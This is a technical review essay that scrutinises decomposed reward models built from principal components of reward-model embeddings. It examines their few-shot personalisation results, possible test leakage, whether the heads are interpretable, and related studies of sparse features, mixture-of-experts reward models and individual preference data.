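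### The number of pairs and heads

Luo and colleagues varied the adaptation set from 3 to 35 pairs on RewardBench and from 1 to 5 on RPR to see how much data a user must provide. They also varied the number of heads from 10 to 140. Accuracy improved with more pairs and levelled off at about 15 on RewardBench. More heads also helped, up to about 100. With only three pairs, the results were unstable, and fewer heads sometimes did better. The pattern was similar for both reward-model backbones.

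Luo and colleagues suggest that a small adaptation set makes it hard to weight many heads correctly, and the closed form shows why. Each extra component adds a projection of μ to estimate from the user's pairs. With few pairs, some of these estimates are mostly noise, and their coefficients can have the wrong sign. As the user labels more pairs, the estimate of μ and the weights become more stable.

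Later components have less variance, so they change the scores less whether or not they matter to anyone. A direction with low variance and consistent labels, like the one in the previous section's four-pair example, would contribute little here too. The levelling off at 100 heads is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Luo and colleagues' proposal that the first 50 components contain the meaningful preferences.

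### A backbone that was not a reward model

The third backbone, gemma-2-9b-it, is a better test of whether PCA can find useful directions by itself.

| Benchmark | Trained single head | Uniform random heads | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |
| RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

The DRM scores 7.1 points higher than the single head on RewardBench and 5.0 points higher on RPR, which are relative improvements of 9.4% and 6.7%. Luo and colleagues report improvements of 7.8% and 26% over the single head in the paper's text, but those figures match the relative gains over the random heads (83.0 / 77.0 = 1.078 and 79.6 / 63.0 = 1.26).

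These results are the most favourable for the principal components. On RPR, they beat the uniform random heads by 16.6 points, about three times the margin over the better control with either reward model. The random heads score well below the single head on RPR, so the user's five pairs are not enough on their own. However, the experiment includes only one kind of random head, and the principal components again have the advantage of keeping more of the variation.

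### What the test categories measure

Luo and colleagues took the adaptation pairs from the benchmarks' test data and don't say whether they removed them before measuring accuracy. The Shared-Base scores suggest that they did not. With Gemma, the scores for the five RPR categories match whole numbers of correct pairs out of 89, 80, 104, 84 and 84. The user-friendliness score of 51.7%, for example, is 46 of 89. Removing a different five pairs for each draw would have made that score vary by about 1.3 points, even if all the heads agreed, but the reported variation is zero.

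Any inflation is small. If the DRM ranked all its adaptation pairs correctly, removing them would lower its RPR average with Gemma from 90.0% to about 89.4%. The random heads' average would fall by a similar amount. In *MiCRo*, Shen and colleagues appear to have removed the adaptation pairs. Their HyRe baseline used 16, and its user-friendliness score of 84.93% equals 62 correct out of 73, the number of pairs left after removing 16 from 89.

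A larger uncertainty is whether the RPR prompts included the criterion, such as a request for humour, which Luo and colleagues don't say. Without it, any fixed head gets exactly half of the full test set by Pitis and colleagues right, so the Llama single head, which averages 84.4% on the five chosen categories, would have to score about 40% on all the others. This is possible if the head happens to reward the qualities in those five categories, but 84.4% is also the level that ordinary reward models reach when given the criterion. Shen and colleagues put the criterion in the prompt when they used RPR, which makes it more likely that Luo and colleagues did too.

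How to interpret the RPR results depends on whether the prompt includes the criterion. If it doesn't, the DRM infers an unstated preference from five comparisons. But if the user has already said what they want in the prompt, the weights may only need to favour directions that measure whether a response fits the request. Those directions could be much the same for humour and scientific rigour.

On RewardBench, a few labels may pick up an even simpler difference between responses. In a test by Lee and colleagues, HyRe scored 72.6% on the benchmark's mathematics pairs when all its adaptation examples came from a different set, made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous. When a tenth of the examples were mathematical, it scored 98.9%. The likely explanation is that reference solutions differ from incorrect ones in some easily recognised way, such as style, and a few examples were enough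 to find the heads that detect it. The heads themselves had not become better at mathematics. The DRM's gain in Reasoning with Gemma, from 75.9% to 87.2%, may have a similar cause, especially since random heads reach 84.3%.

The DRM scores all measure how well a head ranks existing responses. Luo and colleagues did not use a personal reward to train a language model or to select new responses. Lee and colleagues tested selection with HyRe on summaries that people had rated. With 16 adaptation examples, the summaries it picked won 63.5% of comparisons, against 61.4% for equally weighted heads and 50% for random choice. Training is a harder test because the language model learns to produce whatever scores highly, including responses unlike any in the user's few comparisons.

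## Whether the directions have meanings and describe real people

Luo and colleagues present DRMs as both interpretable and adaptable. If one head measured humour and another safety, a user's weights would show what that person cares about. Accuracy alone can't establish that a head measures humour, because the head may rank humorous responses first by detecting something that usually accompanies humour.

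### The best head for each attribute

Luo and colleagues looked for meanings in the directions by scoring each of the top 100 heads on every RPR attribute and reporting the best head for each attribute.

| Attribute | Pairs | Gemma single head | Best Gemma head | Llama single head | Best Llama head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 89 | 50.6% | 79.8% (head_9, head_26) | 71.9% | 89.9% (head_10) |
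| Storytelling | 80 | 66.2% | 82.5% (head_12) | 83.8% | 91.2% (head_5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 104 | 81.7% | 88.5% (head_12) | 87.5% | 98.1% (head_37) |
| Scientific rigour | 84 | 88.1% | 88.1% (head_34) | 94.0% | 96.4% (head_0) |
| Humour | 84 | 69.0% | 96.4% (head_9) | 89.3% | 95.2% (head_7, head_37) |

The heads specialise. No Gemma head averages more than 73.5% over the five attributes. Head_9 scores 96.4% on humour and 79.8% on user-friendliness, so it can average at most 63.8% on the other three. Head_12 leads on storytelling and creativity, and can average at most 65.5% on the other three.

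The scores are somewhat inflated because Luo and colleagues used the test answers to pick each winner from 100 candidates. If every head chose at random, scores on 84 pairs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/84), or 5.5 points. The best of 100 independent heads would then typically score about 64%, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Every winner in the table scored well above 64%.

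A stricter comparison is to assume that all 100 Gemma heads are as accurate in the long run as the trained single head. The best of them would then score about 82% on humour, 64% on user-friendliness, 79% on storytelling and 91% on creativity by luck. The actual best heads clearly exceed these figures on humour and user-friendliness, barely exceed them on storytelling and fall short on creativity. No Gemma head beats the single head on scientific rigour. With Llama, the same calculation shows that user-friendliness and creativity are the only gains that selection is unlikely to explain.

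Even a real gain doesn't show that a head represents the attribute. If humorous responses share a tone, the embedding differences in that category point in similar directions, and many unrelated heads will rank most of the pairs the same way. The random-head control suggests this happens. On Gemma, uniform random heads weighted using five labelled pairs score 90.7% on humour and beat the best single component on creativity (92.0% against 88.5%) and scientific rigour. A weighted mixture has an advantage over any one head, but these results show that a high score on an attribute doesn't require a direction devoted to it.

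Head_9 might measure informality, for example, which would help with both jokes and user-friendly explanations. The Llama heads group the attributes differently, with head_37 leading on creativity and sharing the lead on humour, while head_10 leads on user-friendliness. Heads are numbered only by how much variance their components explain, so head_9 need not mean the same thing on two backbones. But if the components corresponded to basic human preferences, the groupings should be similar. Shen and colleagues also found that single heads led on several attributes in their own model, and suggested that the attributes may be correlated.

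Luo and colleagues say they "did not manually examine each head to identify its corresponding preference attribute" because there are thousands. They warn that nothing in the method controls what a head means, so some heads could capture harmful preferences. Sun and van der Schaar nevertheless repeat the claim that the components are interpretable in their summary of the method.

Labels can mislead even when developers assign them before training. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested a reward model with 19 named heads. On the structured benchmarks RewardBench and HelpSteer2, 17 or 18 of the heads predicted the preferred response better than chance, but only one did on HH-RLHF's ordinary chatbot answers. RPR is also a structured benchmark, so a head's success there may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

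### What the weights and their correlations measure

The head weights are a second source of evidence. Luo and colleagues found that the largest weights for RewardBench's Chat category fall on the first few components. The weights for Chat Hard and Safety are more even, and those for Reasoning are concentrated on heads 1 to 50. They interpret these patterns as reflecting different preference requirements. Part of the pattern may arise because components with more variance produce larger score differences, which move the weights further from equality. The Reasoning pattern also depends on how the 100 heads are numbered. If the 50 components come first and their negatives second, the concentration on heads 1 to 50 may only reflect the arbitrary signs that the PCA software returned.

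Luo and colleagues also correlated the weights for each pair of categories. Storytelling correlates at about 0.87 with both humour and linguistic creativity. Scientific rigour correlates at −0.46 with Chat and −0.35 with storytelling, and many other pairs have correlations close to zero. The researchers suggest that some attributes may be redundant and that scientific rigour may conflict with other preferences.

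The correlation between two categories' sets of weights is approximately the cosine of the angle between their mean differences, within the space that the 50 components span. This follows from the closed form for the weights, in which small projections give w and −w weights that differ in proportion to w · μ, where μ is the category's mean difference.

For example, suppose there are two components, and the mean differences project onto them as (0.3, 0.1) for humour and (0.2, 0.2) for storytelling. The cosine is 0.08 / (0.316 × 0.283), or 0.89. If we compute all four weights from the published formula, with one pair per category, the correlation is 0.90.

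The correlation of 0.87 between humour and storytelling therefore means that their chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in similar ways, with the two mean differences about 30 degrees apart. Any other set of perpendicular directions spanning the same space would give nearly the same result, so the correlations are not evidence that individual components have meanings. They also don't show that people who value rigour dislike storytelling, because no person in the data expressed a view on both. The negative correlation with Chat may not reflect taste, because it comes from comparing two benchmarks with different prompts and sources of responses.

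### Principal components and sparse features

A more direct way to find a component's meaning is to read the pairs that score highest on it, describe what they have in common, and check the description on new pairs. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) did this for PCA and for a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned features.

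In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder turns the input vector into a list of feature strengths, most of which must be zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both to make the sum match the input as closely as possible. Unlike principal components, the feature directions don't have to be perpendicular.

This matters when the real differences between responses aren't perpendicular either. Suppose half of all pairs differ only in whether the response refuses, along (1, 0), and the other half only in formality, along (0.6, 0.8), with either sign equally likely. The covariance matrix has rows (0.68, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.32). Its first principal component is (2, 1), scaled to length one, which lies halfway between refusal and formality. The second component, (−1, 2), also mixes them. Features along the two original directions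 would describe every pair exactly, with only one feature active at a time.

Wedgwood and colleagues combined 27,734 pairs from three collections of human preferences and removed prompts with an objectively correct answer. They used each method to extract 32 features from the differences between the responses' embeddings. GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature from the five pairs with the strongest values. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then judged which response in each of 100 other pairs fitted the description better. A feature counted as interpretable if these judgements matched the feature's values significantly more closely than chance, after a correction for testing many features.

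| Method | Interpretable features, out of 32 | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |

Predictive power is the probability that a classifier using the features can tell a pair in which an AI judge chose the second response from one in which it chose the first. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. The two methods predict the judges' choices about equally well, so one can infer little from the usefulness of a set of components about whether anyone can name them.

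At the same rate, about 6 of a DRM's 50 components would have a readable meaning. The real number could be quite different, because Wedgwood and colleagues used a general-purpose OpenAI text embedding, and training a reward model may arrange its embeddings more clearly around preferences. The use of AI judges is less of a concern for the comparison, because their choices affect the predictive scores but neither method used those choices to find its features.

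### Training components to be distinct

PCA makes the components' scores uncorrelated over the training pairs, but it doesn't encourage a component to specialise in one kind of prompt or preference. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained for specialisation directly. Their reward models are mixtures of experts, in which several linear heads (the experts) share a frozen backbone and a small router network sets the heads' weights for each prompt. They added three terms to the training objective. One favours using few experts per prompt, another spreads the prompts over all the experts, and the third penalises experts whose score differences are correlated.

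On Reddit questions from four broad subject areas, the resulting "sparse" model covered all four without seeing the subject labels. On average, 84.8% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert came from that expert's main subject, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary mixture. However, sparsity lowered overall accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, and by about one point on a larger general collection.

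Wang and colleagues then adapted the general models to seven RPR attributes, using 50 labelled pairs for each and changing only the router.

| Method | Accuracy after adaptation | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture of experts | 72.10% | 25.81 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 53.47% | 9.57 |
| HyRe, with 20 reward models | 49.50% | 5.98 |

The two mixtures have the same architecture, training data and adaptation procedure, so the extra 16-point gain comes from the objective that made the experts distinct. With five pairs, the sparse model still gained about 14 points. The advantage over HyRe depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained the models on votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, HyRe scored slightly higher, 79.97% against 79.18%.

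They cite DRMs but did not test them. The 72.10% isn't comparable with the DRM scores of 90% and above because they used a different backbone and two more attributes, and they seem to have left the criterion out of the prompts. Before adaptation, the multi-objective model ArmoRM averages 38% in their tests on the five attributes that Luo and colleagues used, but 86% in the tests by Shen and colleagues, which include the criterion. The single heads trained by Luo and colleagues score 71% to 85%, much closer to the 86%, which suggests that their prompts included the criterion too.

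The scores across attributes also indicate that the DRM prompts probably included the criterion. Without it, the single reward models in Wang and colleagues' main tests and their LMArena tests each do well on only one of scientific rigour and humour. One scores 76% on rigour and 30% on humour, and the other scores 29% and 89%. The Llama single head in the DRM paper scores about 90% or more on both. If its prompts did include the criterion, head_9's 96.4% may only show that it recognises when a response meets a request for humour.

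The router for the sparse experts receives only the prompt, so each expert represents a kind of request, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". Knowing which experts a user needs can show which kinds of request that user judges differently from other people, but not what the user likes in an answer.

### Preferences of real people

All the "users" in the DRM experiments are benchmark categories. Eldagla and colleagues instead looked for individual preference directions in two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights on a shared set of directions into a part common to everyone and a part specific to that user. Setting the user-specific part to zero shows how much it contributes.

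On Community Alignment, the personal part changed accuracy on new pairs by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Neither removing the penalty on its size nor testing only users with at least 200 pairs made a difference. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

Adapting to new people from a few comparisons, as DRMs do, didn't help either. For 60 people the model had not seen, the shared direction alone scored 66.6%. Adding a personal part learned from five comparisons lowered the score to 65.4%, a loss of 1.24 ± 1.29 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. There was no gain with 10, 25 or 50 comparisons.

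One possible explanation is that the method can't detect individual preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to PRISM's embeddings, giving two groups of users opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The added signal was strong, half the length of a typical embedding difference, so the method could still have missed weaker or less regular differences between people.

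When Eldagla and colleagues tried to compare the method with LoRe, they found a serious error in earlier evidence for personalisation. The code that Bose and colleagues released stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. This added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected text that reached the backbone, so a model could identify the chosen response from its punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed the problem in private correspondence.

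They also found that the direction for a named quality can depend on which language model wrote the examples. A common way to find such a direction is to have a model write pairs of texts that differ in one quality, such as confidence, and average the differences between their embeddings. When two models followed identical instructions for six concepts, their directions for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.67. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so the two directions partly opposed each other. Directions from random halves of one model's examples agreed much better, at about 0.95, so a shortage of examples was not the cause. Since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the RPR responses, the "humour" direction in the DRM experiments may be specific to how that model writes jokes.

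The null result on PRISM and Community Alignment doesn't show that DRMs would fail there. Reward Basis Decomposition learns at most 20 directions from the choices it is modelling, whereas a DRM takes 50 from a much larger collection. The backbone and the rule for setting the weights also differ. One set of directions might capture a preference that another does not.

DRMs face a harder task in one respect, though. Eldagla and colleagues start each new user from the shared direction, so the five pairs are needed only to learn how that person differs from it. A DRM has no such starting point, since equal weights cancel to zero, so it must use five comparisons to learn both what almost everyone likes and how this user differs. This does little harm on RPR, where each category applies one criterion consistently, but it could do a lot of harm with people who mostly agree. Adding the trained single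 head to the mixture with a fixed weight would be a simple remedy.

An experiment in which people judged new responses also found little benefit from individual data. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. One model had learned a separate set of weights for each participant over shared components, much as a DRM does, but used the weights to write responses rather than score them. Participants preferred it to a generic model and to one that received a description of them in its prompt, but it was only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences. Some participants' tastes may have changed in those two years, which would put the personalised model at a disadvantage.

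Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated judgements would. Tests with simulated users can therefore show which method is better on average and still be wrong about individual users. A direct test of DRMs would compute weights from a few of each PRISM participant's choices, then compare how well those weights, the trained single head and another participant's weights predict that person's remaining choices.
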